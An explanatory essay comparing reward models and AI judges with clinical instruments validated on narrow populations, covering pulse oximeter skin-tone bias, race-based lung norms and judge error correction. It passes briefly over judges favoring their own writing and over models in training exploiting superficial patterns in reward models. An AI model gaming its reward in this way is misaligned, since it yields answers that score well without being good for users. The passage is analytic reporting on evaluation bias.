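# Reward models and AI judges validated on narrow populations: lessons from biased clinical instruments

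## Calibration, norms and validation, and how AI systems are scored

Reward models and AI judges are programs that score the writing of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the scores to train new models, pick between candidate answers and rank products. The programs need examples or instructions that show what a good answer is, and these usually come from a small group of people or another language model. Medicine has built instruments in much the same way for decades. A manufacturer or research group measures the people at hand and turns the measurements into a device or an equation, which clinics then use on everybody. What goes wrong when an instrument fitted to one group is used on another, and who notices?

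### A bathroom scale and a growth chart

Broadly defined, an instrument is any device, equation or model that turns an observation into a score used for decisions.

Calibration means fitting an instrument's output to known true values. The maker of a bathroom scale calibrates it by putting known weights on it and adjusting it until the display agrees. Any object of known weight will do, so the maker doesn't need to weigh people. A child growth chart instead gives a norm, which is the range of scores found in a reference population. Its makers weigh a large number of children, sort the weights by age and sex, and draw a line at, say, the weight that 3% of the children fall below. A nurse can then use the chart to call a child's weight normal or low. The reference population is the set of people (or models) whose data determined how an instrument's scores are computed or read.

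Suppose a scale correctly shows that a four-year-old weighs 13 kilograms. A growth chart can still mislead, because whether that weight counts as low depends on which children the chart's makers weighed.

Validation means checking an instrument against a criterion, an independent standard. A certified weight can serve as the criterion for the scale. The chart is harder to validate, because someone would have to follow the children the clinic actually sees and find out whether those below the line are undernourished more often than the rest. Agreement with a second chart drawn from the same children would not validate the first, because the second chart is not an independent standard.

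After a weight chart has been used in a clinic for some years, nobody mentions whose weights went into it. The reference population becomes a hidden default. It is no longer named beside the score, so people treat its members as the normal case.

Often nobody notices when an instrument is less accurate for some user groups. A user group is a set of people who share a trait that may change how an instrument works for them, such as language, dialect, education, age or country. Suppose an instrument is right 95% of the time for a group that makes up 90% of its users, and 70% of the time for everyone else. Its pooled accuracy, the accuracy across all groups, is 92.5%, which gives a reader no reason to look further. People in the smaller group see the bad scores one at a time, so they can't see the pattern. They would want the instrument to have measurement invariance, meaning that the same true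 quality yields the same expected score in every group.

### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to give a response a numerical score. For each comparison, a language model writes two responses to one prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. Developers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Labelers can also rank a longer list of responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, they ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

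The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, r. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a labeler's choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

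P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

For example, a labeler might compare two answers to the question of how to sleep better, a long formatted one (y1) and a plain one-sentence one (y2). Suppose that early in training the model scores them 2.0 and 1.0. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, the formula puts the chance that the labeler prefers the long answer at 7.39/10.11, or 73%. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the labeler chose the long answer and 1.31 if the labeler chose the plain one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the pairs.

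Suppose 100 labelers see this pair and 70 choose the long answer. The best fit makes P equal to 0.7, which requires a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the developers had hired a different group, and only 40 of 100 had chosen the long answer, the best-fit difference for the same two answers would be about −0.41, and the plain answer would score higher.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so 10.85 and 10 fit as well as 0.85 and 0. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) describes preference learning as relying on relative rankings rather than absolute scores. The fitting resembles calibrating a scale, but it uses labelers' votes in place of known weights. A vote also carries little information about how much the voter cared. A difference of 0.85 could come from seventy people with a mild preference for formatting and thirty who could not follow the long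 answer at all. Labelers often say how much better the winner was, but most developers discard that information. Meta used it for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### How an AI judge grades

An AI judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge or a model-based grader, is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. It can be used without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the common formats. In single grading, the judge rates one response, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two responses. Developers can also add a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts.

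The prompt for MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, instructs the judge to be impartial and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reviews literature reporting that pairwise judges are sensitive to the order of answers and favor longer answers and their own writing. Even so, GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

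Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum. The judge scores each criterion, and a program multiplies each score by that criterion's weight and adds the results. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 6 points for advising emergency care, 3 for plain wording and 1 for brevity. A short response that sends the person to hospital in medical jargon would earn 7 out of 10. A developer can inspect the criteria, weights and scores, which is an improvement over seeing only a single number. But someone still chose the weights, and whether wording is plain depends on the reader, whom the rubric does not mention.

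Pairwise and rubric grading can also disagree. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a case in which attorneys recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored with a rubric. The survey also describes a Thai bar exam question that the grading rules did not cover and on which three examiners split. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

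For judges that return a plain verdict of correct or incorrect, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, borrow the arithmetic of medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the judge passes, and specificity the share of truly incorrect ones that it fails. Take their example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the judge passes 45% of responses rightly and another 15% wrongly, and reports 60%. Since both error rates are known, one can work backwards:

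true accuracy = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives 0.3/0.6, the correct 50%. To learn the error rates, an evaluator needs a set of responses that humans have also labeled. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 such responses bring the margin of uncertainty under ten points from end to end.

The correction works when the test set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the labeled set, but not when the judge's error rates differ. If the specificity falls to 0.5 for responses in some dialect and everything else stays the same, the judge passes 70% of those responses. Using the old specificity, the formula then estimates that the model is right 67% of the time, when it is still right only half the time. Lee and colleagues also assume that human labelers agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disputes, which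 is a reasonable simplification for arithmetic problems but a much larger one for advice.

### Where developers use them in late 2026

Training is the best-documented use. In early 2023, most of the interest in how to train language models after their initial training was in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. By 2026, RLHF is one stage among several. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on checkable rewards, in which a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that these rewards make correctness simpler to assess but do not settle what else to reward, such as style or length. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which AI judges apply.

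*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model and uses rules and test cases where it can. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score and so falls between a reward model and an AI judge. The same network writes answers and grades them. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a minimal set of human annotations. Each score therefore reflects fewer people's judgments and more of the model's own.

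Others combine scoring methods. *GLM-5* (2026) uses rules, which are precise but narrow, alongside two kinds of reward model. Models that output only a number give steady signals, but the model in training can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better but are noisier. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's models of October 2026, describes a system that routes each training sample to either a checking program or a reward model. For chat, NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, collected new preference data and averaged the scores over rubrics. When it merged several specialist models into Super, the larger of the two models, the chat specialist received 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. To train its reasoning specialist, NVIDIA had another language model verify even the checkable answers, in mathematics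 and science.

So reward models that output only a number are less widely used than before, but preference data are still in use. It is less clear whether generative reward models are better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that they generalize better, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they do worse on tests of reward models. Size may explain part of the conflict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the models that output only a number did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. All these recipes are for models with published weights, and closed laboratories may use the two types in different proportions.

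Developers also use the scores to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests a rubric-based reward model, ReVeR, for both this use and training. On standard benchmarks, ReVeR picked the response labeled as preferred in 69.1% of pairs on average, against 66.3% for its closest rival. Readers cannot tell from this average whose preferences make up the other 31%.

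AI judges are also used in benchmarks. *Prosa* (2026) used three to score 16 language models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. It discarded, among others, any rubric item that the two best models failed and the worst model passed. This is sensible quality control, but it assumes that the overall ranking is right.

Judges also filter training data. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the educational quality of web page excerpts, then fitted an even smaller model to the verdicts with the Bradley-Terry formula. The test was whether the smaller model recovered GPT-4.1-mini's preferences on new pairs, so GPT-4.1-mini was both the entire reference population and the criterion.

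Finally, AI judges also grade students' essays. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* cites work in which AI judges grading nationwide school-leaving essays agreed with human graders about as well as panels of humans do. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trains a model to score essays and write feedback on them. If a judge favors one group's way of writing, the error directly affects students in these cases, whereas in other uses it affects what a chatbot learns to say.

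### Three routes by which a population enters

The people used to fit an instrument's calibration curve, the rule that translates a raw signal into a score, can affect how accurate it is for everyone else. A pulse oximeter uses such a curve to estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. If the signal relates to blood oxygen differently in people who were absent from the fitting, the device gives them a wrong number. Similarly, a reward model learns which features of a text are associated with labelers' votes, so it gives long, formatted answers high scores if the labelers liked them. Blood samples from the people absent from the fitting can expose the oximeter's error, but a reward model has no equivalent reference measurement.

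Bias can also enter through the norm. A correct measurement may then be misinterpreted, as with the 13-kilogram child, or with lung function tests that compare a patient's results with those of a chosen population. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a similar use of a norm. In training for chat, NVIDIA compared every response with a fixed one from Gemma 4, a Google model, so a response counted as good if it beat Gemma's.

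Finally, bias can enter through the target or a correction factor. Equations for kidney function long included a multiplier for race, and a program for allocating health care predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Designers of AI graders make similar choices. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. This saves computation, but a reader who is new to a subject may need the longer answer. A wrong target is the hardest of these faults to detect, because an instrument can predict it accurately in every group and pass every test that uses the same target as its criterion.

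## Calibration against a measurable truth: the pulse oximeter and skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually for a fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. Doctors use the number to decide who needs extra oxygen or a ventilator. During the COVID-19 pandemic, patients at home used it to decide whether to go to hospital. A laboratory can check the device's reading by measuring saturation directly in a sample of arterial blood, using a machine called a co-oximeter. Researchers had noticed by the late 1980s that oximeters could read too high in people with dark skin, yet manufacturers were still selling devices with that fault in 2026.

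### How the device turns light into a percentage

Kästle, Noller and colleagues (1997), in *A New Family of Sensors for Pulse Oximetry*, describe the design that the electronics company Hewlett-Packard (HP) and its competitors adopted in the 1980s. Two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red and one infrared, shine through the finger onto a light sensor. Blood without oxygen absorbs far more red light than blood with oxygen, while for infrared light the difference is smaller and runs the other way. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but by about the same amount from one moment to the next. Only the arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the part of the signal that pulses comes from arterial blood. The device measures the pulse in each color as a share of the average light in that color, then divides one share by the other:

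R = (red pulse / average red) / (infrared pulse / average infrared)

With the absorption values that Kästle and colleagues give, theory predicts an R of 0.38 at a saturation of 100%, 0.70 at 90% and 1.07 at 80%. Real fingers depart from the theory, mainly because tissue scatters light and LEDs are not ideal light sources. Manufacturers therefore fit the curve to people. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers draw arterial blood, and each blood result supplies the true saturation for one value of R. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write the result in its simplest form:

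reading = C1 − C2 × R

The constants C1 and C2 come from the volunteers.

### Why pigment shifts the reading

Skin color would cancel out exactly if each LED emitted light of a single wavelength, because melanin, the pigment in skin, does not pulse and so dims the pulse and the average light by the same factor. But an LED emits a band some 20 to 50 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter end. The red light that gets through darker skin therefore has a slightly longer wavelength on average, and at longer wavelengths blood with and without oxygen absorb more similar amounts of light. This makes R smaller, which raises the reading.

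In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) tested this explanation in a simulation. The correct calibration curve depended on the amount of melanin with LEDs but not with ideal lasers, which emit a single wavelength. Their main examples use a band of 50 nanometers, the upper end of the usual range, so many real devices should show a smaller effect. They also discuss an earlier simulation that produced a bias in the same direction without any spread in the light source's wavelengths, which suggests more than one cause. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen in living pigs. In a small human trial, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), the bias was evident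 with LED devices but not with a laser one. The direction of the error is well supported, but nobody has settled how much each cause contributes.

No mix of volunteers, however representative, can make the readings accurate for both light and dark skin, because R contains no separate information about skin. Suppose that, at the same true saturation, the signal from dark-skinned volunteers translates into a reading 1.5 points higher than the signal from light-skinned ones. If 85% of the volunteers have light skin, the curve with the smallest squared error reads about 0.2 points low for them and 1.3 points high for the rest. With equal numbers, it reads 0.75 points low for light-skinned volunteers and 0.75 points high for dark-skinned ones. Benner and colleagues likewise argue that changing the volunteers only changes who gets the inaccurate readings.

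Fully correcting the bias requires either a different light source or a measurement of skin tone as a second input. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* suggests that a manual adjustment for skin type may be the most feasible short-term option. Blaney and Fantini prefer lasers, because an adjustment would require someone to assess each patient's skin. Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength light would cut the rate of dangerously misleading readings by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients. These percentages are rough, because they come from drawing a straight line through two points, the average errors for Black and for white patients, and extending it to skin with no melanin.

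### The ear oximeter of the 1970s

The HP 47201A, an oximeter that predated the fingertip clip, sent eight wavelengths of light through the ear. Hewlett Packard History's *Playing by Ear* dates it to late 1974. Merrick and Hayes (1976), in *Continuous, Non-Invasive Measurements of Arterial Blood Oxygen Levels*, report that HP derived the device's constants from volunteers chosen to represent "a broad distribution of racial characteristics", including both sexes, smokers and non-smokers. HP also published separate accuracy figures for Black and non-Black subjects.

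Some later accounts overstate what HP did. Parkins, in *A choppy history of racial bias in oximetry*, writes that HP included 248 Black volunteers, but 248 is the number of measurements, out of 724, that HP took from Black subjects. Parkins also quotes Meir Kryger, a sleep physician at Yale, as recalling that users could calibrate the device with a patient's own blood. According to Merrick and Hayes, however, HP calibrated it in advance, and the routine standardization did not involve the patient.

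Merrick and Hayes state that the device was accurate regardless of skin pigmentation, but their own figures are less favorable. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation, in percentage points) beside the limit in HP's specification.

| True saturation | HP's limit | All subjects | Non-Black subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 1.7 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.90 |
| 80–90% | 2.0 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 2.22 |
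| 70–80% | 2.3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.74 |

In all three ranges, the pooled figures meet the specification but the figures for Black subjects do not. Any reader of the article could have worked this out, because HP printed the groups' figures side by side.

Independent tests of the HP ear oximeter were mostly favorable. *Ear oximetry* (1976) found it relatively insensitive to differences in skin pigmentation. In a harder test, *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991), 33 young Black men pedaled exercise bikes while breathing gas mixtures that simulated different altitudes. The HP device read an average of 0.4 points too low at simulated sea level and 4.8 points too low at 4,000 meters. A rival ear oximeter, the Biox IIA, read 2.1 points too high at sea level and 9.8 too high at 4,000 meters. Each device had shown the same tendency in white people,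 but less strongly. So the HP oximeter had the problem too, but it erred in the safer direction, since a reading that is too low raises a false alarm, while one that is too high hides an emergency.

The HP device weighed 16.7 kilograms and cost $8,200. Pulse oximeters were smaller, cheaper and easier to use, and they replaced it in the 1980s. *Evaluation of the Datascope ACCUSAT pulse oximeter in healthy adults* (1988) checked one of them against the HP device and blood samples in 15 adults of differing skin pigmentation. HP stayed in the field, although Parkins suggests it left. Kästle and colleagues date HP's first pulse oximeters to 1988. But the openness about validation data disappeared. Kryger, who now advises an oximeter company, told Parkins that later manufacturers would not give him theirs.

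It is hard to establish exactly who the early volunteers for fingertip devices were. The best evidence is a 2024 systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*. It found eight laboratory studies of healthy volunteers, with 438 people in all, and only three of the eight assessed skin tone. The share of participants with darker skin or from non-white groups was particularly low in the earlier studies. Philips, which makes oximeters, acknowledges questions about the technology because people with darker skin were under-represented in the original validation studies. Light-skinned volunteers had become the default, and a nurse who sees "94" on the display cannot tell which volunteers were used to calibrate the device.

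### Warnings, from the late 1980s to 2020

The first reports that skin tone affected pulse oximeter readings were anecdotal and date from the late 1980s, according to *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)*. In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in patients on ventilators. Errors of more than four percentage points were over twice as common in Black patients as in white patients.

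Fifteen years later, Philip Bickler, John Feiner and John Severinghaus isolated the effect in a laboratory. For *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005), they tested three brands on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. An operator adjusted the gas each person breathed to hold saturation steady for two to three minutes at levels between 60% and 100%. At true saturations of 60–70%, the devices read an average of 3.56 points too high in dark-skinned subjects and 0.37 too high in light-skinned ones. The gap between the groups was 2.35 points for the Nonin device, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. Severinghaus had run volunteer studies for HP's sensors in the 1990s.

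In 2007, Feiner and colleagues at the same University of California, San Francisco laboratory studied 36 people and again found that accuracy depended on skin pigment, especially at low saturation. Perhaps that qualification made the results easier to set aside, because a patient at 65% is gravely ill and a reading of 69% would alarm a doctor just as much. But in the 2005 experiment, the Nellcor device showed a significant difference at every level of saturation, including the levels where a few points decide a patient's treatment.

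Wider attention came only with the pandemic. Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at MIT, became interested in oximeters when COVID-19 reached her family, and in 2020 she published an essay on their racial bias in Boston Review. According to a fundraising letter from the magazine, the essay caught the attention of hospital doctors in Michigan who were already seeing puzzling discrepancies in oxygen measurements. The magazine had reason to play up its influence, but the order of events is clear enough. Michael Sjoding and colleagues in Michigan searched hospital records for cases where patients had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test at nearly the same time. When the oximeter read 92–96%, which looks reassuring, the blood test showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Doctors call this occult hypoxemia, meaning low oxygen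 that the oximeter fails to show.

Sjoding and colleagues needed no new equipment or volunteers because hospitals had been collecting such pairs for years. Three US senators asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to investigate. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021) at Harvard reported that the agency issued a safety communication about the inaccuracies. Later research examined how the errors affected treatment. Leo Anthony Celi of MIT, who led one such study, told WHYY in *Pulse oximeters are less accurate for Black patients, study finds* that the readings had given doctors a false impression and that patients had received less oxygen than they needed.

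However, hospital records list a patient's race, which is a poor stand-in for skin tone, and a very ill patient's oxygen saturation can change in the minutes between the reading and the blood test. Two of the largest prospective studies had also disagreed. One, of 394 intensive care patients, found more bias in darker skin, and the other, of 400 hospital patients, found no effect. Both relied on subjective judgments of skin tone.

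### What EXAKT measured

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, which addresses these problems. The study, called EXAKT, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. The researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024, and deliberately over-represented people with darker skin. Staff took readings from two of the five models on the same hand and drew arterial blood immediately afterwards, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, a device that records how light or dark and how yellow a surface is, instead of judging it by eye. The lightness and yellowness readings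 combine into an angle, which is about 46 degrees for typical light skin in the study and −44 for typical dark skin.

At the same true saturation, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average on dark skin than on light. NHS guidance told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, so Martin and colleagues also counted how often a device showed more than 94% when the true value was 92% or less. Depending on the model, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with dark skin, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin. For each model, the rate was between 2.3 and 7.1 times as high in dark skin. The choice of model also mattered, since the best model on dark skin missed a smaller share of cases than the worst model did on light skin.

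A difference of about one point in bias can greatly increase the number of missed cases. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and the patient will call for help if the oximeter shows 94% or less. If the device has no bias and its readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, it misses the case when its random error exceeds 2 points, which happens 16% of the time. With a bias of 1.5 points, the readings center on 93.5%, so the device misses the case whenever its random error exceeds 0.5 points, which happens 40% of the time.

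The standard measure of accuracy hardly registers this. Manufacturers report the accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, which combines the average error with the scatter:

ARMS = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

In the example, the bias raises ARMS from 2.0 to 2.5. If dark-skinned people make up 15% of a test group and only their readings are biased, the average error for the whole group is about 0.2 points and the ARMS is 2.08. Judged by these two figures alone, the device looks almost as good as an unbiased one. The share of missed cases for the whole group would be 19.5%, well below the 40% among dark-skinned people.

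Martin and colleagues also found that ARMS mostly reflected random scatter and showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. The average error was misleading too. All five models read too low when the true saturation was high and too high when it was low. A one-point upward shift in dark-skinned patients therefore brought readings closer to the truth when saturation was high and further from it when saturation was low. Since most measurements come from patients with adequate oxygen, an overall average can make the devices look accurate on dark skin, or even more accurate than on light skin.

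The shift also meant fewer false alarms for darker-skinned patients. In the example above, the chance that a patient with a true saturation of 96% gets a reading of 94% or less falls from 16% without the bias to 4% with it. Martin and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the simple view that oximeters work worse in people with darker skin. This caution is fair but limited. If pigment only shifted every reading by the same amount, a device would remain equally good at telling patients with low oxygen from the others, and a different threshold would solve the problem. But in EXAKT, that ability also tended to decline with darker skin. Missing a case is also worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed case may lead to death, whereas a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital.

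EXAKT's main limitation is that its numbers may not apply to people at home. Very ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, and earlier research found that this makes the bias worse. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, so the miss rates were calculated from far fewer than the 11,018 pairs. The exact rates could well differ in healthier users, but all five oximeter models erred in the same direction.

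### The manufacturers' evidence

Manufacturers have disputed that the problem affects all devices. Nonin's *The Effects of Skin Pigmentation and Low Saturation in Oximetry*, citing the San Francisco study of 36 people, reports that skin pigmentation did not affect the company's clip sensor. The 2005 experiment partly supports this. The Nonin model still had a gap, but it was the smallest and was significant only below 70%. Together, the two experiments suggest that some designs are much better than others, as EXAKT also found.

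Companies have also reanalysed their own laboratory records. Two industry-funded analyses of this kind account for 221 of the 438 healthy volunteers in the 2024 review, which reports that it was unclear whether some of the same data also appeared in other included studies. Laboratory volunteers are healthy and usually have good blood flow in their fingers, so a device can pass a laboratory test and still do worse on a ward. In a study of 12 critically ill patients cited by Martin and colleagues, a hospital-grade oximeter with FDA approval considerably overestimated saturation in patients with darker skin. Only five of the patients had dark skin, so the result is a reason for more testing but not enough evidence to judge hospital devices in general.

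Medtronic (2024) says that it now uses the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which covers a wider range of tones than older charts, to make its clinical trials more inclusive. That should make errors easier to find, but it does not remove them, as the fitting example showed.

### What the rules required

The FDA clears a new oximeter if it is similar enough to one already on the market. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix for Pulse Oximeters* argues that this practice has carried the bias of 1980s devices into current ones. A new device that matches an older one can also reproduce its errors on dark skin, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to re-examine the original group of volunteers.

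In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever is larger. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins later searched 767 public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin color, according to Sleep Review. At least one of the terms appeared in 4.1% of the summaries from 1996–2012, 13.8% of those from 2013–2015 and 25% of those from 2016–2024. A company may have tested dark-skinned people without mentioning it in the summary, so these are not exact rates of compliance. But a hospital could not tell from three quarters of the recent summaries whether the device had been tested on people with dark skin. Those that did mention skin often described it only as "dark" or "light".

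Even full compliance would have shown little. Martin and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points between intermediate and dark skin. A laboratory study needs fewer people because its volunteers give cleaner data than intensive care patients, but two are plainly not enough. The international standard for oximeters is even weaker, since it requires ten people of any skin tone and uses ARMS as the only measure of accuracy.

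In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would change much of this. It recommends at least 150 participants with a diverse range of skin tones, 20 to 24 pairs of measurements from each, and an explicit limit on how much the average error may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues suggest that this limit may need to be stricter, because patients and doctors act on thresholds. At the saturations they studied, the draft would treat a difference of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of skin tone as no disparity. The oximeter models in EXAKT differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points across 90 degrees, so most would have met that criterion despite their miss rates. Limiting the difference in missed cases itself would be more direct, although it would require many more measurements near the threshold.

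The draft was still not final in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming fiscal year. Guidance on devices that use artificial intelligence was on the first-tier list.

### An error that a second instrument inherits

Doctors also use oximeter readings to calculate other scores. In sleep apnea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Sleep clinics grade its severity by counting these events, and a common rule counts an event only if the oximeter shows a drop in saturation of at least 4 points. The bias from pigment grows as saturation falls, so it doesn't cancel out when one reading is subtracted from another, as a constant bias would. Suppose a device is correct at 95% and reads 1.5 points too high at 90%. A true drop of 5 points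 then appears as 3.5, and the event isn't counted.

A study from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham is consistent with this. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues used overnight breathing recordings from two large groups of people. They identified events from airflow, which is measured without an oximeter, and then checked how many also met the 4-point rule. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by heart-rate response instead, they found no comparable difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death among Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association.

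The researchers compared people by race, not measured skin tone, and had no arterial blood to show what the true drops were. Some other difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. Still, the oximeter is the most likely cause, because the results agreed across two separate groups of people and the heart rate result was normal. Azarbarzin argues for making the measurement accurate for everyone, not for setting separate diagnostic thresholds for each race. A sleep clinic could hardly have discovered the problem by checking its arithmetic, since it would have counted the drops correctly from inaccurate readings.

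## Norms with no truth to check: lung function and race

The sleep clinics applied a reasonable rule to faulty readings, whereas in lung function testing the readings are usually sound and the problem is the rule. A spirometer measures the volume of air a patient blows into it, and a doctor, employer or insurer then decides whether that volume is normal for the person. Many American laboratories long used different norms for Black and white patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), which publishes standards for lung testing, recommended a single norm for everybody. The change alters whether millions of people are classed as normal or abnormal, and no measurement can show which norm was right.

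### From liters to a verdict

The test records two main volumes. Forced vital capacity (FVC) is all the air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, and FEV1 is the part that comes out in the first second. Tall people have bigger lungs and old people have weaker ones, so 3.5 liters may be excellent for one patient and poor for another. A reference equation therefore supplies a predicted value, which is the typical result for healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and sometimes the same race. Laboratories report the patient's result as a percentage of the predicted value or as a Z-score:

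Z = (measured − predicted) / standard deviation in the reference population

Modern equations correct for skewed data, but the idea is the same. The lower limit of normal is the fifth percentile of the healthy reference population (a Z-score of about −1.645), so 5% of that population counts as abnormal by definition. *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the ATS statement by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023), acknowledges that this cutoff is arbitrary. By contrast, treatment trials influence the cutoffs doctors use for blood pressure.

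Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) point out in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that a reference equation for lung function predicts something that, for sick patients, never happened. For example, the equation might predict 2.6 liters for a 60-year-old woman with lung disease who blows out 2.0. If she had never fallen ill, she might have blown out 2.4 liters or 2.9, and nobody can find out which. The maker of a lung function norm, unlike the maker of an oximeter, therefore has no true value to check the prediction against for the people who need the test.

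Researchers have checked lung function equations on healthy volunteers, meaning people who don't smoke and have no diagnosed lung disease. This shows whether an equation describes the volunteers, but not whether their lungs are as good as they could have been. Premature birth, polluted air and childhood infections can all stunt lung growth, often without leading to a diagnosis. If one group suffers more of them, a separate norm for that group will count some of the damage as normal.

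### How race entered the norms

John Hutchinson, a physician who worked for a life insurance company, established the spirometer as a scientific tool. In 1846 he published measurements of 2,130 people, sorted by occupation, social status and body type. Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation doctor in the American South, sorted his measurements by race and reported a "deficiency" of 20% in Black people. After the Civil War, the astronomer Benjamin Gould found that average lung capacity among Union soldiers was 4–12% lower in Black soldiers.

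Gould did not explicitly link lung capacity to human potential, so his figures looked neutral, and later papers cited them into the 21st century. But as Bhakta and colleagues note, he didn't mention that formerly enslaved soldiers had eaten worse, slept in more crowded camps and caught more tuberculosis and typhoid. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, presented smaller lungs as proof of inferiority. The Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that social conditions, including those in crowded cities, had affected Black people's lungs. Researchers still debate how much of the gap comes from such exposures.

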